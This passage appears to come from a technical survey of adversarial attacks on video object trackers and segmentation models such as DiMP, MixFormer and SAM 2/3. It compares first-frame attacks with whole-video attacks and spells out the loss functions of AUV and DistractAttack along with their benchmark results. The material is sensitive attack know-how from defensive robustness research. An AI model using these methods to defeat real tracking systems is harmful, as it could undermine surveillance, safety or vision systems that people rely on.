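| AlexNet | 85.3 / 6.4 | 86.6 / 8.1 | 74.6 / 65.9 |
| MobileNet | 86.4 / 32.3 | 87.8 / 31.0 | 51.4 / 44.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 / 58.0 | 90.3 / 53.2 | 23.8 / 20.4 |

Guo and colleagues write that updating makes the drop larger, and they attribute this to updates from adversarial frames. The drop is larger with updating for MobileNet and ResNet-50 but not for AlexNet, where it is 78.5 points with updating and 78.9 without. For ResNet-50, updating improves precision by 2.5 points on clean video but reduces it by 4.8 points under attack, even though the perturbations were made for the version without updating.

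The steering results show the opposite effect, with all three updating trackers harder to lead along a chosen path. Guo and colleagues don't comment on this. A perturbation computed on the fixed version probably becomes less accurate as updates change the tracker's features. That matters more for steering, which requires the box to be in a particular place, than for making the tracker fail.

Yan and colleagues also compare DaSiamRPN with and without UpdateNet, again adding perturbations made for a different tracker to every search region. On LaSOT, the attack lowers the success score from 45.8% to 40.0% without UpdateNet and from 46.5% to 39.9% with it. UpdateNet's small benefit disappears under attack, but the tracker scores almost the same with it as without it. DiMP falls from 55.9% to 49.2%, nearly the same drop as DaSiamRPN with UpdateNet.

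These results can't settle the question for first-frame attacks, which corrupt the template from the start. When an attacker alters the search regions instead, the template starts clean and every update mixes in altered pixels, even if the tracker stays on the target. If each crop carries roughly the same error Δ, the template's error after t updates is (1 − (1 − γ)^t) Δ, which rises from zero towards Δ. After a first-frame attack, the error starts at Δ, and each update reduces it as long as the tracker is on the target. An updating tracker could therefore be more vulnerable than a fixed one to per-frame attacks but less vulnerable to first-frame attacks.

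### Altering the first frame for DiMP and Ocean

Nakka and Salzmann ran the most direct test. They applied the cooling-shrinking template generator, which was made for SiamRPN++, to five other trackers with a budget of 8. Two of these trackers, DiMP and the online version of Ocean, update themselves during tracking, and they learn their target filters in similar ways. Each cell gives the clean score and the score with an altered template.

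| Tracker | Updates? | OTB100 success (%) | UAV123 success (%) | LaSOT success (%) | VOT2018 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | No | 65.7 / 61.3 | 60.2 / 54.1 | 45.0 / 46.5 | 0.400 / 0.265 |
| SiamBAN | No | 69.2 / 59.0 | 60.3 / 47.8 | 51.3 / 46.2 | 0.340 / 0.190 |
| SiamCAR | No | 69.6 / 65.7 | 61.9 / 58.0 | 45.2 / 35.2 | 0.360 / 0.280 |
| DiMP | Yes | 65.0 / 64.9 | 63.3 / 61.4 | 56.9 / 50.1 | 0.323 / 0.362 |
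| Ocean (online) | Yes | 66.9 / 61.4 | 58.4 / 52.4 | 48.7 / 44.6 | 0.374 / 0.189 |

The two updating trackers behave differently. DiMP's scores barely change on OTB100 and UAV123, and on VOT2018 it scores higher with the altered template and restarts 47 times instead of 64. The perturbation is unlikely to have helped, so small differences in this table may be due to chance. Ocean loses 8% of its success score on OTB100 and 10% on UAV123, which is within the range of the fixed trackers. On VOT2018 it loses about half of its EAO, more than any fixed tracker, and its restarts rise from 47 to 124.

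This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that trackers which update almost stop working after an attack, but it doesn't show that updating protects a tracker. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that both of the updating trackers are more robust on short videos, but their conclusion fits DiMP much better than Ocean.

DiMP's resistance probably has another cause. It also withstands perturbations of the search regions, which leave the first frame clean, so the updates have nothing to repair. Nakka and Salzmann tried nine versions of their training loss on OTB100, and DiMP's precision stayed between 82.7% and 85.8%, compared with 84.7% on clean video. Patterns made for SiamRPN++ don't seem to transfer well to DiMP, which works differently. An attack computed with DiMP's own gradients might do much better.

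The VOT2018 figures also say little about recovery, because every restart brings in a newly altered template and removes whatever the updates had repaired.

LaSOT's videos are longer than OTB100's, so updates have more time to help or harm the tracker. DiMP loses almost nothing on OTB100 but 12% of its success score on LaSOT. SiamCAR, which never updates, also loses more on LaSOT (22%) than on OTB100 (6%), so DiMP's larger loss isn't clear evidence that updates slowly contaminate the template.

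Nakka and Salzmann do argue that updates corrupt the filters once a tracker has drifted, which would be most noticeable in long videos. They base this on their reused perturbation and not on the template attack. Under the reused perturbation, the share of precision that DiMP loses rises from 1% on OTB100 to 26% on LaSOT, and Ocean's rises from 50% to 76%. SiamCAR's rises from 59% to 83%. All three increases are about 25 percentage points, so the results on long videos don't require corrupted updates as an explanation. A tracker with a fixed template also has more time to lose its target for good. (Their text says that DiMP's precision on LaSOT falls from 51.3% to 41.2%. Their table has 64.2% and 47.5%, and the numbers in the text are success scores, the first of them SiamBAN's.)

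A better test would run Ocean with and without its online part on the same altered first frames, and compare how the error changes over the video. It should also vary the attack's strength, because under the running-average model, updating should help below some strength and hurt above it. Nakka and Salzmann's template attack is near the weak end. Even on the tracker it was made for, it did far less damage than the optimised attack of 2020, which had twice the budget.

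### Transformer trackers

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked several newer trackers on GOT-10k. Their version of the cooling-shrinking attack alters both the template and the search regions, so its effect can't be attributed to the first frame alone. They also ran Jia and colleagues' black-box IoU Attack, which alters every frame. The table gives average overlap in percent.

| Tracker | Reference | Clean | Cooling-shrinking, template and search regions | IoU Attack |
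|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | Fixed template | 72.3 | 67.9 | 53.2 |
| MixFormer | Original and second template | 69.6 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| ROMTrack | Original template and variation tokens | 72.9 | 71.6 | 59.7 |
| DiMP | Retrained classifier | 60.2 | not run | 54.9 |

Trackers with a fixed template are not consistently more or less robust than those that update it. Under the cooling-shrinking attack, TransT, which keeps its template fixed, loses 6% of its overlap, while MixFormer and ROMTrack, which update theirs, lose 8% and 2%. Under the IoU Attack, TransT loses the most, 26%, but SiamRPN, which is also fixed, loses only 10%, the same as MixFormer. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attribute the robustness of newer transformer trackers to deeper attention between the template and the search region. Deeper attention could well matter more than updating, but these comparisons can't separate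 the two effects.

They left DiMP out of the cooling-shrinking test because they considered it to have no template or search region. Yan and colleagues, who say it has both, attacked it, as did Nakka and Salzmann. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since DiMP learns from a crop of the first frame but doesn't use it as a template in the Siamese sense. A "template attack on DiMP" is therefore an attack on training data, and it may affect the classifier differently from how a template attack affects a Siamese tracker.

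MixFormer and ROMTrack also faced weaker attacks than TransT. SPARK and RTAA, a similar gradient attack, need a list of candidate boxes with scores. TransT produces such a list, and attacks using TransT's own gradients cut its average overlap to 13.7% and 4.8%, respectively. MixFormer and ROMTrack output a single box, so neither attack could run on them in this form. Their small performance losses therefore don't show how they would respond to an attack designed for them.

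Two later attacks get around this obstacle. *TrackPGD* (2024) computes its loss from the mask that some transformer trackers draw around the target, so it only works on trackers that output a mask. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) generates a list of false boxes around the one box the tracker predicts and computes the loss on those. It reports that ABBG outperforms existing attacks on MixFormer, ROMTrack and a version of TransT. Both methods work from the tracker's output and do not specifically target its stored template.

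An attacker could still adapt the approach to the first frame by cutting a search region from that frame, predicting a box in it, and optimising the template against that box. The 2020 feature loss would be even simpler because it needs no candidates. Nobody seems to have published such a test on STARK, MixFormer or ROMTrack using the tracker's own gradients.

*Only Once Attack* comes closest to answering this question. According to its abstract, the attack works without retraining on transformer trackers and on deep discriminative trackers, the family that includes ATOM and DiMP. This is the broadest claim so far that a first-frame attack carries over to these kinds of trackers. The abstract doesn't name the trackers or give a figure for each, so we can't tell how much performance they lose compared with trackers that use a fixed template.

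### Entering through an update

Updates also expose the tracker to an attacker who can't alter the first frame, because the attacker could wait until the tracker is about to store a new crop and alter only that frame. There appears to be no published attack timed this way, though per-frame attacks on updating trackers contaminate the stored features as a side effect.

The effect of a single altered frame would depend on the update method. In a running average with γ = 0.01, it contributes 1% of the template, so the attacker would have to alter 69 crops in a row to supply half. In a classifier trained on 50 equally weighted crops, it contributes 2% of the examples. If the tracker replaces a whole second template, one altered frame supplies all of it and stays until the next replacement. Trackers that update this way, such as STARK and MixFormer, would therefore be especially vulnerable.

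The attacker would have to get past the confidence test, which turns the problem into

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ subject to s(x + δ) ≥ τ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the crop that the tracker is about to store, s its confidence score and τ the threshold. The perturbation has to move the crop's features as far as possible while the tracker remains sure that it has found the target. These aims conflict, because features that have moved a long way should also match less well. The original template would still be clean and would counteract the altered one. A first-frame attack has neither problem, since the tracker accepts its first crop without any test. If the tracker begins with two copies of that crop, the attack corrupts both templates at once.

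The reused perturbation with a false position might pass a confidence test, although it was not designed to, because its false box often kept long-term SiamRPN++'s confidence score high. A tracker that updates its template based on a similar score would then store a crop from the false position. That crop contains the small object-like patch that the attacker adds to every frame, so the new template would almost perfectly match the patch in the next search region.

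## How does a corrupted first frame persist in trackers with a memory bank?

SAM 2 and similar trackers update their representation of the target in every frame. Like STARK and MixFormer, they also keep the first frame for the whole video, even if an attacker has altered it. The evidence on how much this matters comes from video object segmentation, a form of tracking in which the model marks the target's pixels instead of drawing a box around it.

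### From a prompt to a memory entry

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) lets the user mark the target with clicks, a box or a mask. An image encoder turns the whole frame into a grid of features, and a decoder combines this grid with the prompt to predict a first mask. A memory encoder then shrinks the mask, adds it to the image features cell by cell, and blends the two with a few small convolution layers. The resulting memory entry records what each part of the frame looks like and whether it belongs to the target.

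The next frame has no prompt. SAM 2 compares that frame's image features with the stored entries, and the decoder predicts a mask from the result. The memory encoder turns the frame and its mask into another entry, and the cycle repeats. For each frame, SAM 2 also stores an object pointer, a short vector from the decoder that summarises the target, and uses it when processing later frames.

*A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) describes a bank that holds the first frame and the six most recent ones. Each new frame replaces the oldest of the six. *TinySAM 2* (2026) describes the same rule. At 30 frames per second, the six recent entries cover a fifth of a second. Prompted frames have a separate, limited queue, and the first frame stays there permanently only because there are normally no other prompted frames to displace it. A user who kept adding prompts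 would eventually push it out.

SAM 2 labels recent memory entries with their position in time but leaves prompted entries unlabelled. Ravi and colleagues explain that training offers fewer examples of prompted frames, and that in use these frames may come from a very different point in the video. SAM 2 therefore uses the entry for the prompted first frame in the same form at frame 1,000 as at frame 2.

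*SAM 3* (2025) adds a detector that finds the objects matching a phrase, and follows each object the same way as SAM 2. The detector searches every frame for new objects, so after a first-frame attack on a language prompt, it might still find the target in a later clean frame.

Two older models, XMem and Cutie, also start from a marked target and then rely on memory. XMem bases its memory design on the Atkinson–Shiffrin model of human memory, which has separate short-term and long-term stores. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) treats all four models as one family, in which the first memory entry is a permanent anchor.

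### Stored labels instead of a single template

A Siamese tracker asks how closely each part of the search region resembles the template. In a memory tracker, each part of the new frame looks for the stored parts it resembles and takes over their labels. Shen and colleagues write this step, in simplified form, as

Aᵢ = softmax(Fᵢ Bᵀ) B + Fᵢ

where Fᵢ holds the image features of frame i, B the stored entries, and Aᵢ the features that the decoder receives.

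Suppose a patch of the target in frame 2 matches stored target cells with a total weight of 0.8 and stored background cells with a weight of 0.2. If target cells are labeled 1 and background cells 0, the patch receives a score of 0.8, and the decoder marks it as target. An attacker can lower this score in two ways. Changing the stored image features weakens the match to the target cells, so the patch matches background cells most closely. Changing the stored mask leaves the match intact but sets the target cells' labels to 0, so the patch receives 0 however well it matches.

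| | Siamese tracker with a fixed template | SAM 2 with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stored from the first frame | Features of the target crop | Features of the whole frame, combined with the mask |
| Stored from later frames | Last position and size | Six recent entries and object pointers |
| Where the tracker looks | A search region around the last position | The whole frame |
| Possible output | Always a box | A mask, or a report that the target is absent |

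SAM 2 processes the whole frame, so a bad prediction can't move the target out of view, as it can in trackers that search only a region around the last prediction. Any damage that lasts after the attack stops must therefore come mainly from what SAM 2 has stored in its memory bank.

The corruption is strongest at frame 2, when the memory bank contains only the altered first entry. By frame 8 the bank also holds six entries made from clean images, but SAM 2 used the altered entry to help predict their masks. If those masks are wrong, the new entries pair clean images with false labels. Each recent entry is dropped after a fifth of a second, but it can pass the error to later entries before then, so the error can persist indefinitely.

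### Two first-frame attacks from 2023

*Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation with Hard Region Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the segmentation model's gradients to find the parts of the first frame where target and background are easiest to confuse. The gradients are used to build a hardness map that guides the perturbation. Like Chen and colleagues' attack, which chooses candidates from the middle of the ranking, this attack concentrates on decisions that a small change can reverse. The attack, which later papers call ARA, doesn't require knowledge of the target's category. It substantially degraded several leading models on three benchmarks.

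Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2023) also alter only the first frame in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Video Object Segmentation via One-shot Adversarial Attacks*. Their white-box attack, VOSPGD, gives more weight to the objects and their boundaries, because a loss that weights all pixels equally can produce a perturbation that mostly affects the background, misses some of the targets when there are several, or leaves the outlines intact. For black-box attacks, they augment the first frame to simulate the history that a model would have stored, which helps the perturbation transfer to other models.

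*Distractors are the Real Enemy* describes how VOSPGD works on SAM 2. The attacker writes the perturbed first frame to memory, then shows the model the clean first frame again as if it were the next frame of the video. In symbols, the attacker looks for

max ℓ(S(I₁ | E(I₁ + δ)), M₁), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where I₁ is the first frame, E(I₁ + δ) the memory entry made from its perturbed version, S the mask that the model predicts for the clean frame with that entry in memory, M₁ the correct mask, and ℓ a measure of error.

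Chen and colleagues simulated tracking in much the same way in 2020, with two crops of one picture. The replay is a hard test for the attacker, because the target in the query looks exactly like the target in memory, apart from the perturbation. But it reproduces only frame 2, when the bank holds a single entry, so it doesn't test whether later entries would repair the damage. The replay still seems to be enough for attacking SAM 2.1, whose average J&F fell from 87.2 to 29.6 under ARA and 24.5 under VOSPGD.

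### What an empty first mask leaves behind

Shen and colleagues found a reason why an attack can appear to succeed in the first frame but not last. The user sees a binary mask that marks each pixel as inside or outside the target. The memory encoder instead uses the soft values behind that mask, which express how strongly the model takes each pixel to be part of the target. If an attack lowers these values just below the cut-off, the visible mask is empty, but a weak representation of the target still enters memory.

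A simplified calculation shows how a faint trace of the target in the first frame can let it reappear later. Suppose the target's soft value is 0.3 in the first frame and the mask includes only values above 0.5. For each later frame, which is clean, the decoder reads the average of all stored values and outputs 1.5 times that average. Frame 2 then gives 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so the mask is still empty. Frame 3 uses the average of 0.3 and 0.45 and gives 0.56, so the target reappears. Frame 4 gives 0.66. If the attack had reduced the first value to 0, every later value would also be 0. A real decoder doesn't multiply by a fixed factor, and if it weakened the trace, the target would fade even from 0.3.

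There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Shen and colleagues show that the target remains faintly visible in a memory entry whose output mask is empty, but they do not isolate the effect of this faint trace. One could test it by rounding the soft mask values to 0 or 1 before they reach the memory encoder. If the traces allow recovery, older attacks that empty the first mask should then last longer.

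They also include ARA and VOSPGD among the attacks that target the output mask rather than the memory. This conflicts with how *Distractors are the Real Enemy* describes VOSPGD. An attack that scores a replayed clean frame measures what the model can still retrieve from the corrupted entry, so any useful trace of the target would raise the attacker's loss. The criticism better fits attacks that stop at the first mask.

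### Corrupting the entry and flattening what later frames read

AUV, the attack by Shen and colleagues, adds one universal perturbation to every frame of every video, including the first. Its main results help explain why corruption persists in memory, but they don't measure an attack on the first frame alone.

The loss for the first frame compares three memory entries. Ẽ₁ is the entry that the attacked model stores. E₁ contains the soft mask that the model predicts on the clean image, and E₁⁰ contains a mask of zeros, which means that there is no target anywhere. With n as the number of values in an entry, the loss is

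L_init = ‖Ẽ₁ − E₁⁰‖² / n + exp(−10 ‖Ẽ₁ − E₁‖² / n)

The first term pulls the stored entry towards an entry without a target, and the second pushes it away from the correct entry. Suppose the correct and empty entries differ by a mean squared distance of 0.2. Before the attack has any effect, Ẽ₁ equals E₁ and the loss is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. If the attack succeeds completely, Ẽ₁ equals E₁⁰ and the loss is 0 + exp(−2), or about 0.14.

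All three entries use the perturbed image and differ only in the mask. The loss therefore rewards removing the target's label, including its soft traces, more than changing how the encoder represents the image. This aim is narrower than "corrupting the memory feature" suggests, and it corresponds to the second way of misleading a memory tracker described above.

For later frames, AUV works on the features Aᵢ that the decoder receives after the comparison with memory. Normally these features stand out where the target is. The second loss measures how much they vary across the frame:

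L_prop = Σ ‖Ãᵢ(x, y) − μ̃ᵢ‖² / n over all positions (x, y)

where Ãᵢ(x, y) is the feature vector at one position, μ̃ᵢ the average over all positions, and n the number of values in the feature map. If four positions have the values 9, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 3 and the loss is 12. If the attack changes them to 3.3, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.9, the average is still 3 but the loss is only 0.03, and the position of the target hardly stands out. The decoder then predicts a poor mask, which enters memory and affects the following frames.

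The total loss is L_init, weighted by λ, plus the sum of L_prop over the later frames. Shen and colleagues first train the perturbation on initial frames alone, then on eight-frame sequences with both losses. They found that training with both losses from the start was unstable because the memory still contained a clear target, which counteracted L_prop.

### How quickly does tracking fail, and how often does it recover?

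When the user supplies a mask, AUV with a budget of 10 reduces SAM 3's J&F on DAVIS17's 30 validation videos from 92.2 to 8.4. Shen and colleagues retrained the older attacks on SAM 3 with the same data and budget, and added those attacks' perturbations to every frame too.

| Attack on SAM 3 (DAVIS17, J&F) | Mask prompt | Point prompt | Box prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
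| VOSPGD, retrained as a universal attack | 61.2 | 19.8 | 54.5 |
| UAP-SAM2, an earlier universal attack on SAM 2 | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 |
| AUV | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

AUV's advantage is largest with mask prompts. A mask gives the model the outline that it would otherwise have to find in a perturbed image from a click, so an attack on the first predicted mask should have less effect. The 61.2 for VOSPGD is weak evidence of how the original method performs, because that method computes a perturbation for one particular first frame.

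AUV depends much less on the prompt. A perturbation trained with mask prompts also works with points and boxes, which Shen and colleagues attribute to memory entries being almost identical whichever prompt produced them. The entries have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 1.00 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.61 to 0.86 for decoder features. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because all the entries contain the same image, so the transfer between prompts is better evidence that the prompt matters little.

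To measure timing, Shen and colleagues count a frame as valid if the unattacked model scores above 0.3 on it, and as collapsed if the attack at least halves that score. Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame as a share of all valid frames, and coverage is the share of valid frames that collapse.

| Attack on SAM 3 (mask prompts) | DAVIS17 latency / coverage (%) | YouTube-VOS 2019 latency / coverage (%) |
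|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2 | 52.5 / 35.9 | 50.9 / 41.1 |
| AUV | 5.5 / 89.2 | 8.6 / 85.1 |

The average latency is 52.5%, but a video without any collapsed frame counts as 100%. Immediate failure in half the videos and no failure in the rest would give about the same average, so the figure doesn't mean that tracking typically fails halfway through a video.

Subtracting latency and coverage from 100% gives roughly the share of valid frames that come after the first collapse but are not themselves collapsed. On DAVIS17 this is about 5% for AUV and 12% for UAP-SAM2, so after the first collapse the model tracks acceptably in about 6% of the remaining frames under AUV and about a quarter under UAP-SAM2. This supports the claim that AUV makes recovery rarer, but most of the difference in coverage arises because UAP-SAM2 takes longer to cause the first collapse. Rarer recovery and earlier collapse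 overlap as explanations, because a model that recovers by the first scored frame would never count as collapsed.

AUV also works when it begins in the middle of a video. When the perturbation starts at frame 20, tracking collapses on 88.1% of the valid frames from then on, even though the permanent first entry in the memory bank is clean. One clean entry is evidently not enough to protect SAM 3 when the attacker keeps altering later frames.

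The attack is weaker on other datasets. SAM 3's J&F falls from 78.4 to 21.1 on MOSEv1 and from 60.3 to 24.6 on MOSEv2, two sets of crowded scenes in which targets often disappear. An empty mask may be the correct answer in some of those frames, which would keep the scores from falling to zero. The budget matters greatly on DAVIS17, where J&F is 18.1 with a budget of 6 but 55.6 with a budget of 4. On MOSEv2, the smallest budget oddly does more damage than the largest, reducing J&F to 21.0.

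The same training procedure works against the other memory trackers. With mask prompts on DAVIS17, XMem falls from 86.2 to 24.0, Cutie from 87.9 to 18.3, and a mid-sized SAM 2.1 from 89.0 to 12.1. Shen and colleagues also made that SAM 2.1 discard three quarters of its unprompted memory entries at every frame, but its score under attack rose only to 18.2. The corrupted first entry and some of the later ones remained in the bank. The current frame was also perturbed, so this test can't show how much of the damage came from each source.

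### The same perturbation on the first frame alone

One experiment isolates the first frame. Shen and colleagues trained three versions of the perturbation and added each to the first frame only, the later frames only, or all frames. The table gives J&F for SAM 3 on DAVIS17, where the clean score is 92.2.

| Frames used in training | First frame altered | Later frames altered | All frames altered |
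|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later only | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

With the full training, altering only the first frame lowers SAM 3's score by about 69 points, which is 82% of the loss from altering every frame. Leaving all the later frames clean therefore recovers only 15 points. The result is similar on YouTube-VOS 2019, where the score falls from 89.7 to 24.1 with one altered frame and to 14.0 with all frames altered. On MOSEv1, it falls from 78.4 to 29.5 and 21.1, respectively.

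These figures probably understate what a first-frame attacker could do, because the perturbation is the same for every video and was trained only for attacks that also alter the later frames. An attacker who computed a perturbation for one specific first frame could exploit that frame's target and background.

Training on first frames alone gives a weaker first-frame attack (47.2) than training on whole sequences (23.3), as it does on the other two benchmarks. During the longer training, the features used in later frames depend partly on the first entry, so the second loss also rewards damage to that entry. The attacker's aim is to disrupt how later frames use the entry, and making it resemble an empty one is apparently an imperfect substitute. VOSPGD targets this use directly by replaying the first frame, which adds only one extra pass through the model per step.

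If the perturbation trained only on later frames is also added to the first frame, the attack becomes much weaker, and J&F rises from 13.6 to 28.9. This is likely because the perturbation shifts the features of all frames in a similar direction, so the altered target in later frames matches the altered target in memory better than it would match a clean one. Full training removes this effect on DAVIS17, presumably because it also erases the label that a good match would retrieve.

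Shen and colleagues do not report latency or coverage for the attack on the first frame alone. An average J&F of 23.3 could mean that SAM 3 permanently loses the target in most videos, or that it fails at first in nearly all of them and recovers towards the end.

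## On SAM 2, does altering one frame do more damage than altering all of them?

In the most direct comparison on SAM 2, altering one frame did far more damage than altering all of them. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues made this comparison with DistractAttack, the white-box attack they present in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*. Their whole-video version computes one perturbation per video and adds it to every frame, so it can't leave the later frames clean. An attacker who may alter each frame separately can copy the best first-frame attack and leave the rest of the video clean, so the best possible whole-video attack can't be weaker than the best first-frame attack.

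### Finding rivals for the target

SAM 2's decoder proposes several masks for each frame and keeps the one with the highest predicted overlap. In ten clean videos, Gebremedhin and colleagues found that as the model's confidence fell, the proposals diverged and more of the decoder's attention went outside the target. They took the rejected masks and the stray attention as clues to which objects could replace the target. They designed the attack to move the mask onto these objects, which they call distractors.

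The attack runs two copies of the tracker side by side from the same prompt, one on clean frames and one with the perturbation. It uses the clean copy to build a record of the target's appearance. Each entry is a pair of averages of the image encoder's features, one taken inside the mask and one outside it, and the record holds at most 20 pairs. After the first frame, the attack adds a pair only if the prediction is confident and the target's features differ enough from those already stored.

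The attack then collects rival regions from three sources. It compares each clean frame with the record and picks places outside the mask that resemble the target more than the background. It also takes rejected masks that lie away from the chosen one. Finally, it picks places outside the target that receive unusually strong attention in the perturbed copy.

A second record holds up to ten distractors. If a new region's features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with a stored distractor, the attack blends them into that entry with a weight of 10%. Otherwise, the attack stores them in an empty slot or, if the record is full, in place of the entry with the fewest updates. Distractors that keep appearing therefore tend to stay.

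### Three losses

The attack minimises the sum of three losses with equal weights:

L = L_mask + L_disp + L_clut

Minimizing L_mask removes the mask from the target. L_mask is the average of −log(1 − p) over the pixels that the clean copy assigns to the target, where p is the perturbed copy's probability that a pixel belongs to the target. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.05. Other pixels don't count, so the mask can reappear on another object.

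L_disp rewards exactly that. For each rival region j, the attack averages −log p over the region's pixels, which gives a low value when the mask covers the region. It then adds up these averages with the weights

wⱼ = exp(aⱼ / 0.1) / Σ exp(a_q / 0.1) over all rival regions q

where aⱼ is the region's highest cosine similarity to any stored distractor. Two regions with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 receive weights of 88% and 12%. SAM 2 follows a single object, so pushing the mask towards several rivals at once would weaken the attack.

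L_clut works on the features instead of the mask. For a feature vector v from the perturbed copy, it computes

L(v) = −log(D / (D + T))

where D is the sum of exp(cos(v, e) / 0.07) over the stored distractors e, and T is the same sum over the stored target features. Suppose each record has one entry, and v has a similarity of 0.9 to the target and 0.6 to the distractor. The loss is then about 4.3, and if the two similarities change places, it drops to about 0.01. The attack applies this loss to the average features of the frame and to individual patches on the target.

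After each pass, the attack moves every pixel value one step in the direction that lowers the total loss and clips the result to the perturbation budget. The first-frame version changes only the first frame, though it may still run up to 20 frames of the video through both copies to fill the two records.

### One frame against a hundred

Gebremedhin and colleagues attacked SAM 2.1-Large with ten optimisation passes per video. They used 104 tracking videos from LaSOT, its extension LaSOT-ext, GOT-10k and the underwater collection UTB180, and marked each target with a box. They also used 100 segmentation videos, 25 each from DAVIS 2017, YouTube-VOS 2018, MOSEv2 and SA-V, and gave the tracker the correct first mask. Each video was a 100-frame window, just over three seconds at 30 frames per second.

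The reported metric for the tracking videos is tracking quality (Q), the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, counting a frame as 1 when the tracker correctly reports that the target is absent. The predicted box is the tightest one around the predicted mask. The reported metric for the segmentation videos is J&F.

They adapted several older attacks to the same conditions. Five come from image segmentation, and FAN is the generator that Liang and colleagues built for Siamese trackers. UAP-SAM2, from *Vanish into Thin Air* by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), was designed specifically for SAM 2. ARA, by Li and colleagues, and VOSPGD, by Jiang and colleagues, are first-frame attacks with no whole-video version. The whole-video attacks had a budget of 8, and the first-frame attacks had a budget of 4.

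| Attack | Q, all frames altered | Q, first frame altered | J&F, all frames altered | J&F, first frame altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.836 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| AttackSAM | 0.798 | 0.816 | 76.6 | 61.5 |
| DarkSAM | 0.772 | 0.803 | 72.8 | 57.6 |
| CPA | 0.756 | 0.791 | 70.2 | 52.5 |
| SegPGD | 0.735 | 0.775 | 68.2 | 46.6 |
| UAD | 0.718 | 0.764 | 66.9 | 43.5 |
| FAN | 0.701 | 0.354 | 64.2 | 40.3 |
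| UAP-SAM2 | 0.689 | 0.245 | 58.7 | 33.4 |
| ARA | not applicable | 0.213 | not applicable | 29.6 |
| VOSPGD | not applicable | 0.172 | not applicable | 24.5 |
| DistractAttack | 0.420 | 0.076 | 51.0 | 19.6 |

With box prompts, the five image attacks do slightly less damage when they alter only the first frame than when they alter the whole video, so concentrating on one frame doesn't make up for a weak objective. The other three attacks, FAN, UAP-SAM2 and DistractAttack, do much more damage that way. With mask prompts, all eight attacks do more damage through the first frame. This is odd, because a mask prompt should be harder to attack than a box. Gebremedhin and colleagues don't comment on it.

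UAD's first-frame Q of 0.764 is probably an error. In the same row, SAM 2.1 predicts no target in 31% of the frames where the target is visible and misses it completely in another 2%. These frames all score 0, so Q can be at most about 0.67 unless the target is absent from many other frames.

The unequal budgets favour the whole-video attack, and DistractAttack's advantage through the first frame is even larger when they match.

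| Budget | All frames altered, Q / J&F | First frame altered, Q / J&F |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.562 / 62.0 | 0.076 / 19.6 |
| 8 | 0.420 / 51.0 | 0.069 / 18.7 |
| 16 | 0.390 / 49.9 | 0.046 / 17.8 |

Altering one frame with a budget of 4 does far more damage than altering a hundred frames with a budget of 16. Altering one frame also does more damage on each of the four tracking datasets. The gap is widest on LaSOT, where Q is 0.443 with all frames altered and 0.010 with one altered, and narrowest on UTB180, where the values are 0.385 and 0.156.

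### A missing mask or a misplaced one?

The two versions of DistractAttack fail in different ways. The table divides the frames where the target is visible, again with budgets of 8 and 4.

| Frames altered | Mask overlaps the target (%) | Mask misses the target (%) | No target reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| All | 73.4 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| First only | 25.0 | 9.3 | 65.7 |

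Gebremedhin and colleagues conclude that a whole-video perturbation sustains misdirection, while a first-frame perturbation mostly produces empty masks. They are clearly right about the empty masks, but the overall share of misplaced masks is nearly the same under both attacks. At a budget of 16, it is slightly higher for the first-frame attack (10.0% against 9.5%). Misplaced masks make up about 41% of complete misses under the whole-video attack, compared with 12% under the first-frame attack, mainly because the whole-video attack causes fewer failures overall.

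Much of the whole-video damage comes from inaccurate masks that still overlap the target. If those masks had stayed as accurate as on clean video, Q would have been about 0.62, so complete misses explain only about half of the fall to 0.420. Some of the rest could come from masks that spread over both the target and a neighbouring object, because the boxes around them would be much too large.

The ablation suggests that distractors matter even in the first-frame results, where empty masks dominate. The table gives Q and, after the slash, the percentage of visible-target frames with a misplaced mask.

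| Losses used | All frames altered (ε = 8) | First frame altered (ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| L_mask only | 0.631 / 2.8 | 0.497 / 0.8 |
| Without L_mask | 0.561 / 9.9 | 0.244 / 12.0 |
| Without L_disp | 0.502 / 7.0 | 0.291 / 3.9 |
| Without L_clut | 0.491 / 7.8 | 0.202 / 4.1 |
| All three | 0.420 / 10.8 | 0.076 / 9.3 |

Suppressing the mask alone is a weak attack, with a first-frame Q of 0.497. Adding the two losses that use distractors lowers it to 0.076. The choice and weighting of distractors also matter. When the attack chose distractors only by their resemblance to the target, the first-frame Q was 0.312, which is worse for the attacker than leaving out L_disp. When it weighted all distractor regions equally, Q was 0.145.

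The first-frame attack doesn't need videos with obvious distractors. Under this attack, average Q is 0.083 on LaSOT and UTB180 scenes chosen for their distractors, compared with 0.071 on the two general datasets. Under the whole-video attack, misplaced masks are more common in the distractor scenes, at 14.7% of frames against 8.0%. The first-frame attack seems to use distractors mainly as a direction in which to push the stored features, and SAM 2 then often finds no match at all.

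### What the attacker sees in advance

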